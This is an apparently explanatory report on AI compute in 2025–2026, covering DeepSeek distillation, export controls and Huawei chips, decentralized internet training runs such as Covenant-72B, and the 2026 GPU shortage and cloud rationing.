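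Other groups distilled R1 into larger models. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) compare several of these projects in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*. All the models in the next table started from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Project | Training examples | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled model | 800,000 | 72.6 |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7 |
| Light-R1 | about 76,000 | 73.0 |
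| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 |

Light-R1 matched DeepSeek with a tenth of the examples by selecting difficult problems. LIMO, which drew on several models besides R1, achieved most of that performance with fewer than a thousand examples. Some scores in this field may be too high because the training data included test questions. Of the projects in the survey, only Light-R1 and LIMO describe proper checks for this, and Light-R1 reports that several public datasets contained parts of the MATH-500 benchmark.

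### What the reproductions did not reproduce

These projects needed little compute because other companies had already done the pretraining. If Hugging Face's examples were about as long as DeepSeek's, which averaged 5,355 tokens, training OpenR1-Distill-7B took around 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or a day and a half on eight H100s at 40% utilisation. That is less than 1/8,000 of the compute used to pretrain V3. Alibaba reports pretraining Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens. At that maximum, pretraining the 7-billion-parameter model would have taken nearly 2,000 times as much compute as Hugging Face's training.

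R1's answers also came from a model that took almost three million GPU-hours to train. Distillation passes on some of that model's ability, but it doesn't show that anyone else could create that ability from scratch. None of these projects pretrained a model like V3 or repeated R1's reinforcement learning at full scale.

Many people tried GRPO on small models. In February 2025, Hugging Face described one developer who applied it to a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and reached 51% on the GSM8K mathematics test, ten points above Alibaba's own post-trained version. People had not yet achieved similar gains with Llama 3. Researchers at Sea AI Lab in Singapore found that some pretrained models would already check and correct their own reasoning if prompted to. The choice of starting model may therefore explain part of the apparent success of reinforcement learning.

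A lack of chips does not fully explain why Open-R1 stopped after its first step. The 512 H100s that generated its data could have completed the 147,000 GPU-hours reported for R1 in about 12 days. But a first attempt would have needed many trial runs, DeepSeek had not released the problems it used to train R1, and the cluster had other users. V3's final run alone, by contrast, would have occupied those GPUs for more than seven months.

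### Whether the controls worked

V3 is a poor test of the current export controls, although some people concluded from R1 that the controls had failed, because a Chinese company had caught up with o1 on restricted hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule, which were nearly as good as the best American ones. The controls that might have stopped this run came into force only in October 2023, and they did not remove chips already in China. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* notes that DeepSeek has never said whether any of its Nvidia chips were subject to export bans, so it may also have had some it could not lawfully buy.

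DeepSeek's own statements support the view that the controls work slowly, by limiting how much hardware a company can add. Zhao and colleagues designed the network for V3's training cluster to connect up to 16,384 GPUs in theory, but write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000. In April 2026 DeepSeek charged up to 12 times as much for the larger version of its new model as for the smaller one, and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*.

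The shortage affects some Chinese companies more than others. Zhao and colleagues list Alibaba and ByteDance, along with Google, xAI and Meta, among the companies that train on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. DeepSeek is much smaller than Alibaba or ByteDance and would have had fewer GPUs than they did even without export controls.

A third view, that scarcity made DeepSeek more efficient, is partly true, mainly for the design choices that worked around NVLink limits. DeepSeek was already using sparse experts in its previous model, and every company has a reason to double the speed of its arithmetic. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies can use them too, and the efficiency gains don't cancel out those companies' much larger supply of chips.

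Part of DeepSeek's apparent efficiency may also have come from American compute. A Chinese company that trains on answers from an American model benefits from the compute used to train that model, just as Hugging Face benefited from the compute used to train R1. In April 2026 the White House accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an industrial scale. DeepSeek has said it did not intentionally use synthetic data from OpenAI.

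The evidence suggests that the controls reduced the amount of compute DeepSeek could use without preventing it from building a very good model. No one can observe how much further DeepSeek would have got with 16,000 GPUs.

### Nvidia's return to China

The Trump administration argues that selling chips to China can protect the American lead. According to Free Malaysia Today's *US gives green light to Nvidia H200 chip exports to China* (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks argues that sales discourage Huawei and other Chinese chip makers from redoubling their efforts to catch up. In April 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek's models came out on Huawei chips first.

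In January 2026 the US administration allowed exports to China of Nvidia's H200, which computes as fast as the H100 but has more memory. An outside laboratory must test the chips first, and Nvidia must certify that American customers have enough. China may receive at most half as many as Nvidia sells in the United States and may not use them for military purposes. The US government takes a 25% fee. Nvidia still may not export its newer, faster Blackwell chips to China.

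Saif Khan, a technology official in the Biden White House, estimated that the rule would let China buy about two million chips, roughly as much compute as a typical American AI company has. Chinese companies had already ordered more than that, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock.

Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that only a very small quantity of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. Beijing was an obstacle as well as Washington, because it also decides which imports to permit. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. Each company's American licence reportedly covers up to 100,000 chips, most of which must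 stay outside the mainland.

Even one such allowance would be large by DeepSeek's standards. If each GPU worked as fast as those that trained V3, and using more of them caused no loss of efficiency, 100,000 H200s would repeat V3's pretraining in 27 hours.

### DeepSeek-V4 and Huawei's chips

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, in two versions called Pro and Flash. Quartz reports that DeepSeek pretrained both on more than 32 trillion tokens, over twice as many as it used for V3. Huawei said part of Flash's training ran on its Ascend chips, but neither Huawei nor DeepSeek has disclosed how the work was split between Huawei and Nvidia hardware.

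DeepSeek estimates that V4 is 3 to 6 months behind the best closed models. In *DeepSeek V4*, the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk agrees that the model leads other Chinese open models on benchmarks but suspects that its real gap with the closed models is larger. These estimates compare only released models, so they miss any lead American companies have in unreleased ones. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found that Chinese laboratories dominated open-weight models in mid-2026, and that the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 was still better at programming than Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

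Huawei's chips have made more progress in running models than in training them. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports a Shenzhen government statement that the team post-trained this version of V4 in June 2026 on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. The team adjusted all the parameters, which was a real advance, but post-training can be a very small part of the total compute, as it was for V3. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) describes Chinese chip makers as still struggling with training.

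Software is part of the difficulty, because most AI programs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and Huawei's equivalent has far fewer users. NDTV Profit's *China's DeepSeek Teams Up With Huawei To Advance Ascend Chip Infra* reports that DeepSeek and Huawei have worked together on a system of 128 Ascend 950 chips, and that DeepSeek has published programming tools for Ascend. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek also released the software it uses to run its models on Ascend, so other Chinese companies no longer have to write their own.

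DeepSeek reportedly plans to pretrain its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend 950, according to industry sources cited by the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily in November (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, expects the training to happen in 2027. V5 would be DeepSeek's first large model pretrained on Huawei chips.

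Huawei's Ascend 950 communicates with other chips faster than the H800 but computes more slowly. The Russian technology site iXBT gives its specifications in *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026). The training version exchanges data with other chips at 2,000 GB/s, five times the H800's rate, so DeepSeek would have less need to work around slow communication. The version for running models reaches 1,784 trillion operations a second with 4-bit numbers, while an H800 manages slightly more with 8-bit ones. DeepSeek would therefore need more chips for the same work, and many other customers want them. Huawei reportedly aimed to ship about 750,000 Ascend 950s in 2026, according to domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China’s AI race*. SMIC, which manufactures them, has limited capacity for advanced chips because other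 restrictions keep it from buying the best production equipment.

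## Training over the internet with scattered GPUs

DeepSeek had fewer chips than it wanted, but it had 2,048 of them in one place. Small companies, universities and volunteers are more likely to have a server or a few GPUs each, in separate locations. Since 2024, several groups have pooled such hardware over the internet and trained language models from scratch. The largest well-documented run, Covenant-72B, took about 50% more compute than GPT-3. However, it used servers that few individuals could afford, and investors in a cryptocurrency indirectly paid for them.

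### Why ordinary training needs a fast network

In ordinary training, as in the Apertus run, the copies of a model combine their corrections after every step. A model with 10 billion parameters has 10 billion corrections, which total 160 gigabits at 16 bits each. The fastest networks between servers in a data centre carry up to 3,200 gigabits a second and could move this in a twentieth of a second, while an internet connection of one gigabit a second would take 160 seconds.

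The American start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model called INTELLECT-1 over the internet in 2024. Each server had eight H100s and took about 23 seconds to complete a training step. If the servers had synchronised after every step at one gigabit a second, they would have waited 160 seconds each time, leaving the GPUs idle 87% of the time.

Home connections are slower still. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) takes 60 megabits a second as a typical upload speed. At that rate, training a model like DeepSeek-V3 by the ordinary method would take 5,000 years.

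### Sending less, less often

Most of these projects build on DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. Every site holds a complete copy of the model. One round goes as follows:

- All sites start with the same parameters, and each has its own share of the text.
- Each site trains by itself for many steps, using a version of the usual method, Adam.
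- Each site subtracts its new parameters from those it started with. The difference represents everything the site learned in that round.
- The sites exchange these differences and average them.
- A second training method, the outer optimiser, uses the average to update the shared model. It also carries over some momentum from earlier rounds, so changes that keep pointing the same way build up. The sites then start the next round from the updated model.

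Without the momentum, the update for k sites is:

average difference = (1 ÷ k) × sum over all sites of (shared model − site's model)

new shared model = shared model − outer learning rate × average difference

If the servers in the example synchronise every 100 steps, they calculate for 38 minutes and then wait 160 seconds, so they are busy 93% of the time. Sending 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones halves the wait and raises this to 97%. In practice the exchange moves about twice as much data, because the sites must add up the differences and then send back the total.

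Training this way differs from ordinary training because the sites' models drift apart during each round. Douillard and colleagues found no loss of quality with eight sites and 500 times less communication. But in later measurements cited by Epoch AI, going from one site to eight reduced model quality as much as losing a third of the training compute. If that trend continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a data centre to train an equally good model.

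### INTELLECT-1 and Consilience

INTELLECT-1 was trained on a trillion tokens in 42 days, according to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024). The training used up to 14 servers at a time across North America, Europe and Asia, which synchronised every 100 steps. Synchronisation typically took 103 seconds when all the servers were in the United States, and the GPUs spent 95.7% of their time calculating. Using servers on all three continents raised the synchronisation time to 469 seconds and reduced the time spent calculating to 83%. Overall, the chips ran at 36 to 41% of their peak, about the same as Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B, though Meta had to coordinate 16,000 GPUs instead of 112.

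The system worked well when single servers joined or left. When four of 12 dropped out at once, the team went back to a checkpoint. Each new server had to download the whole model and its training state, which took 30 to 60 minutes, and the team paused the other servers during the download.

Nous Research, another American start-up, trained a 40-billion-parameter model called Consilience on its Psyche network in 2025. Its method synchronises after every step but sends very little data each time. The software picks out the strongest patterns in each correction and can send just their signs, plus or minus, without their sizes. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* reports that leaving out the sizes shrinks the data by a further factor of more than three.

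The table compares the internet runs with centrally trained models. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) tested all of the models the same way in *Covenant-72B*, without worked examples in the prompts. The compute figures are estimates from the rule of six, and the average score covers seven tests of knowledge and common sense. K2 is a fully open model from the LLM360 project.

| Model | Training | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Average score | MMLU |
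|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | 57.7 | 32.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | Central | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 61.3 | 41.7 |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 49.0 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 69.6 | 67.1 |
| K2 | Central | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 69.3 | 65.5 |
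| Llama 2 70B | Central | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 71.3 | 65.6 |

INTELLECT-1 performs slightly worse than Llama 2 7B, which was trained with 40% more compute but is more than a year older. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 about equal to a small Qwen programming model from the same period that was trained with similar compute.

Consilience did much worse. It was trained with over three times the compute of Llama 2 7B, yet its MMLU score is no better than guessing among four answers. The developers of a rival model ran this test. Some of Consilience's training text was also code or in languages other than English, which would lower its scores on English tests. Neither seems enough to explain the gap. Nous called Consilience the largest distributed pretraining run up to then, but ended the run and announced in *The Next Phase of Psyche* a move "from provability to performance".

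Nous later got a more encouraging result when it post-trained its Hermes 4.3 model twice, once in the usual way and once on 24 Psyche nodes. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that the Psyche version did better on a set of tests and trained just as fast. The experiment covered only post-training, so it doesn't show what went wrong with Consilience.

### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI finished its 72-billion-parameter model in March 2026. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the pretraining run, whereas Prime Intellect and Nous had chosen who could take part in theirs. At least 70 participants joined over the course of the run, and up to 20 contributed to each round.

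The team synchronised every 30 steps and compressed the differences by dividing them into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sending only the 64 largest in each block, with 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This reduces a block from 131,072 bits, at 32 bits per number, to 896, a factor of 146. Each site keeps what it didn't send and adds most of it to the next round's difference, so a small change that keeps recurring is eventually sent.

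Lidin and colleagues report that each round took 20 minutes of computation and 70 seconds of communication, so the GPUs were busy 94.5% of the time. They say this assumes download speeds of no more than 500 megabits a second. But each site's compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, and receiving 19 of them at that speed would take ten minutes. Perhaps the limit applied to each of a site's eight GPUs, or the connections were faster. A site limited to 500 megabits a second in total would have spent at least a third of its time waiting.

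An open run also needs protection against people who send useless updates or copy someone else's. Covenant's software tested a sample of the updates by measuring how much each one reduced the model's loss. It also assigned each participant specific text to train on. If an update reduced the loss more on other text than on the assigned text, the participant had probably not trained on it and got a negative score. About 24 participants sent updates in an average round, and the software used the best 17.

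Covenant's model is about as good as K2, which took slightly more compute. This is strong evidence that training over the internet can work at this scale, but it doesn't rule out some loss of quality. Covenant used carefully filtered web text from 2024, while Llama 2 dates from 2023, and better text alone can raise scores considerably. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model, which had two and a half times as much compute, scored 74.7 on MMLU, though under different test conditions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with a model like Covenant's in 2023 or 2024, but that it may seem old-fashioned in 2026.

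0G Labs (2026) disputes the record, saying in a press release that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025. The company gives no token count or test scores, so its run is hard to compare with Covenant's. It promised to train the model again in public and release the weights.

### GPUs in people's homes

Covenant's participants needed at least eight B200s each, because every site had to hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a 72-billion-parameter model takes 1.15 terabytes of memory, and eight B200s have about 1.5 terabytes. At $27,000 per GPU, the price of an older H200, a server with eight GPUs would cost over $200,000.

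Pluralis Research designed its Agora system for people with a single gaming GPU. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) split an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven groups of layers, so that each GPU held only one group. Small coordinating programs sent every batch of text through one GPU per group and then back again to calculate the corrections. These programs used faster GPUs more often and skipped any that had gone offline.

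Splitting the model solves the memory problem but creates more traffic, because intermediate results must cross the internet for every batch. Pluralis restricted these results to a much smaller set of numbers, which cut the traffic about a hundredfold. GPUs holding the same layers also occasionally averaged a small part of their parameters without pausing training.

The model trained on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Contributors used 330 machines over the run, most of them with consumer GPUs. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. For the same theoretical computing power, the system processed 63% as many tokens as a central H100 cluster. The model's loss stayed close to that of a centrally trained reference model. This comparison is better controlled than any in the table.

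The run was small, however. At 170,000 tokens a second, these machines together did about as much useful work as 22 H100s at 40% utilisation, or roughly three servers. The run took 2.6 × 10²² FLOP in total, less than half as much as INTELLECT-1. Another group, Chutes, announced an 8-billion-parameter run on gaming GPUs in September 2026 and put its cost at $6,500, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026). The announcement gives no token count, so the cost can't be compared with other runs.

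### Why INTELLECT-3 used one cluster

Reinforcement learning for reasoning suits scattered GPUs better than pretraining does. Most of the work is generating answers to problems, and the GPUs that do this don't need to communicate with one another. They only have to download the latest model and send back text.

Prime Intellect tried training over the internet in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, starting from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which already reasoned well. Outside contributors generated answers for the model to train on, while a trusted central cluster updated the model. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) report in *INTELLECT-2* that the contributors did about four and a half times as much computing as the central cluster. Each new version of the model was 62 gigabytes and took 14 minutes to reach everyone. Contributors kept working with a slightly older version during the download, so they lost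 almost no time.

The system worked, but the model barely improved. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 76.6% to 78.8%, and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 66.1% to 67.8%. The model became slightly worse at following instructions. The team thought a better starting model or better training problems would have helped, since Alibaba had already trained QwQ extensively with reinforcement learning.

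For INTELLECT-3, released later that year, Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster, with up to 512 H200s and a fast internal network. The company started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 90.8% on the 2024 AIME.

A single cluster was probably more attractive for INTELLECT-3 for several reasons. The model takes up 212 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so sending each version to contributors at INTELLECT-2's speed would have taken 48 minutes. Updating a model this large was demanding even inside the cluster, where one way of exchanging data overloaded the network. INTELLECT-3 also learned software engineering by running code, and the INTELLECT-2 team had warned that harder programming tasks would need stronger safeguards on contributors'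 machines. Finally, a company that can get 512 H200s in one place has little to gain from distributing the work.

The compute needed for pretraining helps explain the choice of another company's base model. Pretraining a model with 12 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the amount used for Apertus, takes 18 times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 did. At INTELLECT-1's pace, it would have taken two years.

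### How far the method can scale

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest internet training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At the end of 2025, these runs still used about a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute, and Covenant-72B has not changed that. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that the groups doing this training can gather enough GPUs for that this decade, but it doesn't think slow connections will be the main limit.

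Epoch AI uses two earlier networks to estimate how many GPUs could be attracted to training over the internet. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that rate, a 100-day training run would total 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times as much as Apertus took. Bitcoin miners own around $30 billion of equipment, and the same sum would buy an AI data centre large enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, several times Grok 4's total. Epoch AI concludes that today's training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold.

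Even the lower figure may be hard to reach. Folding@home gave each computer a separate task, so a slow machine on a slow connection could still help. Bitcoin miners earn a currency they can sell straight away, whereas a trained model may turn out to be worthless.

The starting point may also be lower than Epoch AI's figure suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Covenant's network runs at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. But the settings that Lidin and colleagues published imply about 8.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s with 20 participants, which is roughly 3,500 times slower.

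Covenant trained its 72-billion-parameter model on Subnet 3, a section of the Bittensor cryptocurrency network, and its settings imply that training took about 80 days. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (April 2026) described plans to train a trillion-parameter model there. If that model used all its parameters for every token, training would take three years at the same speed, even on the same amount of text. With Covenant's method, each participant would also need about 11 servers instead of one to hold the model. The plan therefore depends on a sparser design, a way to split the model between sites, or many more GPUs.

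Large companies can use these methods too. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects from training by hyperscalers across several of their own data centres. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a run that draws 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites, more power than a company could easily get in one place. Large companies can link their sites with dedicated fibre, so slow communication would delay them less than it delays volunteers.

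### Who supplied the GPUs

Thirty sponsors gave Prime Intellect time on H100 servers to train INTELLECT-1. They included companies such as Hugging Face and Arcee as well as individuals, many of whom used pseudonyms. At 38% utilisation, the run needed about 44,000 GPU-hours, worth $88,000 at $2 an hour. Having many sponsors meant that Prime Intellect didn't have to find one willing to provide everything, and that no single sponsor could end the run by leaving. One sponsor could have given that much, however, and CoreWeave's gift to EleutherAI was worth far more. The pool of donors was also fairly small. The INTELLECT-2 team thanks 18 contributors, of whom eight had also supported INTELLECT-1 and two appear to be members of the team.

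Nous relies partly on venture capital. The investment firm Paradigm put $50 million into the company, according to Coinlive. Nous argues that data centres around the world have idle GPUs that a network like Psyche could use, especially as the largest companies replace older chips.

Covenant's participants earned cryptocurrency. Bittensor issues tokens called TAO and distributes them among more than a hundred subnets, each devoted to a different AI task. The people who do the computing and those who check its quality both receive a share, according to CVJ.CH's *Bittensor und TAO*. BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf* reports that the network has issued 3,600 TAO a day since December 2025. That is worth roughly $1 million a day at about $294 per token, the price after a sharp fall in spring 2026.

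Renting Covenant's 160 GPUs would have cost about $11,500 a day at the $3 per GPU-hour that Karpathy paid for older H100s, so a few per cent of the new tokens could have covered the rent. The money comes from people who buy TAO, mostly in the hope that its price will rise. These buyers don't have to care about the model, but participants have less reason to stay if the price falls.

This arrangement also left Covenant dependent on someone else's network. Within weeks of releasing the model, the company quit Bittensor, calling it "decentralization theatre". The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* reports that Bittensor's token, TAO, lost 15% of its value in two hours. Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves responded by promising new rules on subnet ownership.

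Internet training has therefore widened access mainly for the organisers of training runs. Covenant AI trained a 72-billion-parameter model without owning a cluster or winning a large grant, which EleutherAI could not do in 2021. Participants still needed to buy or rent a server that costs more than many houses. Only Agora let people with ordinary GPUs join pretraining, and its model was about an eighth the size of Covenant AI's.

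Pluralis hopes to pay contributors a share of the model's earnings. Because each machine holds only some of the layers, no contributor can copy the whole model and use it without paying. But this works only if the complete weights stay secret, so contributors could not download the model they trained and study it.

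## The GPU shortage of 2026: how clouds decide who gets chips

Each of Covenant's participants needed one server with eight GPUs, and Marin needed 768 GPUs in one place. Either would have been hard to rent in the spring of 2026. Demand for AI services had outgrown the supply of chips, the hourly price of Nvidia's newest GPUs had risen by almost half in two months, and many providers had no GPUs left for small customers at any price. By December some rental prices were falling again but were still far above their January level.

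### From chip design to electricity

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design most of the world's AI accelerators, but they pay other companies to make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC prints the circuits onto wafers, silicon discs that it later cuts into dozens of chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. TSMC then mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a thin, densely wired layer of silicon, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that a wafer is finished about ten weeks before the accelerator goes on sale and that packaging starts about eight weeks before. The buyer still needs servers, a data centre and enough electricity to run them.

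A shortage at any of these steps limits the whole chain, and the main bottleneck has changed over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC increased its packaging capacity from at most 16,000 wafers a month in late 2023 to between 65,000 and 75,000 by the end of 2025, and memory then became the main bottleneck.

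Memory was still short in 2026, partly because newer accelerators carry much more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 for the H200. High-bandwidth memory also takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves less for servers, phones and PCs. All three suppliers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

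The memory shortage also affected GPU rentals indirectly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that server makers raised their prices in early 2026 by more than their extra memory costs. Some cloud companies then delayed or cancelled server orders because they no longer expected to earn enough from them, which kept GPUs off the rental market just as demand was rising.

Fabrication became the other main constraint. Nvidia, Google and Amazon are all moving their newest accelerators to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which Apple and other phone and computer companies already used. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI will take just under 60% of this process's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC can't expand capacity quickly because it must first build the cleanrooms that house the machines, so extra wafers must come mainly from other customers.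 If phone makers gave up a quarter of their 3-nanometre wafers for 2026, TSMC could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, provided there was enough memory for them.

Analysts disagree about how scarce packaging capacity is. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues called it tight but easing, while the research firm TrendForce still described a shortage in April, according to I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*. Either way, more packaging alone would produce few extra accelerators, because TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the number of wafers it expects to have.

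Data centres and power were short in many places. Local opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of American data-centre projects in 2025, by one count in Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*. J.J. Kardwell, who runs the cloud company Vultr, said in spring 2026 that customers had already claimed all the power available that year. But Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis told Hindustan Times that there were too few chips to fill the data centres under construction, which suggests that chips were the tighter limit overall. Construction delays can still leave a customer without computing capacity. An infrastructure company promised both money and capacity to Arcee, which trained a 400-billion-parameter open model, but the deal collapsed when the company's data centre fell behind schedule.

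Large buyers have an advantage long before GPUs reach cloud providers. Nvidia reserved wafers, packaging and memory early, according to TrendForce, and Google was slower to secure some components. TSMC gives AI customers priority over phone makers because it earns more from their chips and they order years ahead. Cloud providers apply much the same preferences to their own customers.

### Prices in 2023 and 2026

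Clouds had also rationed GPUs in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT caused a shortage two years after the one that delayed EleutherAI's cluster. That April, The Information's *AI Developers Stymied by Server Shortage at AWS, Microsoft, Google* reported that the large clouds were limiting customers' access to AI servers and that some customers waited months. An index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the average price of an H100 at $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023. As supply caught up, the price fell to $2.84 by October 2025.

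AI agents halted a fall in H100 prices that most observers had expected to continue as Nvidia's faster Blackwell generation (the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300) replaced the H100. Agents are programs that carry out long tasks, such as writing software, by themselves, and they use far more computing than a chatbot that answers one question at a time. Business customers' use of OpenAI's models rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March 2026. The annualised revenue of Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion in April 2026.

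In April 2026, renting a Blackwell GPU cost $4.08 an hour, up 48% from $2.75 two months earlier, according to Ornn, a New York company that tracks GPU prices. The Wall Street Journal reported these figures in an article that appeared in Hindustan Times as *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* summarised the Journal's report.

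For a group that wants to train a model, the rise is easy to convert into money. Suppose it needs 792 GPUs, or 11 full racks of the kind Marin used, for 90 days:

792 GPUs × 90 days × 24 hours ≈ 1.71 million GPU-hours

That costs $4.7 million at $2.75 an hour and $7.0 million at $4.08. A group that raised the lower amount in February would have been a third short by April.

These are spot prices, which move quickly and differ between sources, so the upward trend is much more certain than the size of any one increase. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, also using Ornn's data, reported that the B200's price rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April, while SemiAnalysis's index put it at $3.68 in April.

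Older chips became more expensive too, because customers who couldn't get Blackwell GPUs rented whatever else they could find. According to SemiAnalysis, a one-year contract for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites Ornn data showing that by autumn the H200 cost 160% more than in January and the H100 35% more. Even the A100, the six-year-old chip on which EleutherAI and Meta trained their copies of GPT-3, cost more than at the start of the year.

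On 1 October, the neocloud Nebius raised its hourly price for an H100 rented without a long commitment from $3.85 to $4.50. At the new price, the GPU time used for Olmo 3, which Ai2 had valued at $2.75 million, would cost $6.2 million.

### Who got the GPUs

Advertised prices reflected little of the shortage. SemiAnalysis's H100 index stood at $2.80 in March 2026, slightly lower than in October, although on-demand H100s had sold out in February. Providers usually keep on-demand prices fixed, so when demand rises, the chips run out before the price changes. Customers who already had on-demand GPUs kept them.

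SemiAnalysis, which studies the GPU market and helps AI companies find GPUs, looked for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026. Half the providers it asked had sold out, and most said no GPUs of that generation would become available. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due to open before August or September. Some large neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers.

Where a provider did have GPUs, it could choose its customers. Exame's *Startups sufocadas* (2026), a second-hand account in a Brazilian business magazine, describes several rules at Microsoft:

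- Customers who wanted Blackwell GPUs had to rent at least 1,000 of them for a year.
- Microsoft gave priority to the roughly 1,000 companies that spend the most on its cloud.
- It could withdraw GPUs from a customer who left them idle for a few hours.

Exame adds that Microsoft and Amazon were directing GPUs to their own teams and large corporate customers. Microsoft employees expected the waits to last at least until the end of 2026. Some of the start-ups that had to wait were backed by Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, two of the richest venture capital firms, so a lack of money can't have been the only problem.

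The rule about idle GPUs would be awkward for a group training its first large model. A software fault can leave its GPUs idle for hours, as happened with BLOOM. An experienced company can run other work in the meantime, but a group with one project may have nothing else ready to run.

The Wall Street Journal's reporters found similar conditions elsewhere and named more of their sources. Their October 2026 article, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, reports that clouds had begun to require multi-year contracts, often with 30% of the cost in advance. Some start-ups also had to find a guarantor who would pay if they couldn't. In late 2025, CoreWeave, which had once lent EleutherAI its GPUs for free, had already begun asking its smaller customers to commit to at least three years instead of one.

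Some refusals had little to do with price. In one case from the Journal's article, a start-up in the Y Combinator programme needed 120 GPUs for two months in 2025 and could not find a suitable contract. At $2 per GPU-hour, they would have cost about $350,000, which an investor-backed company can often afford. That is less than half the value of CoreWeave's gift to EleutherAI.

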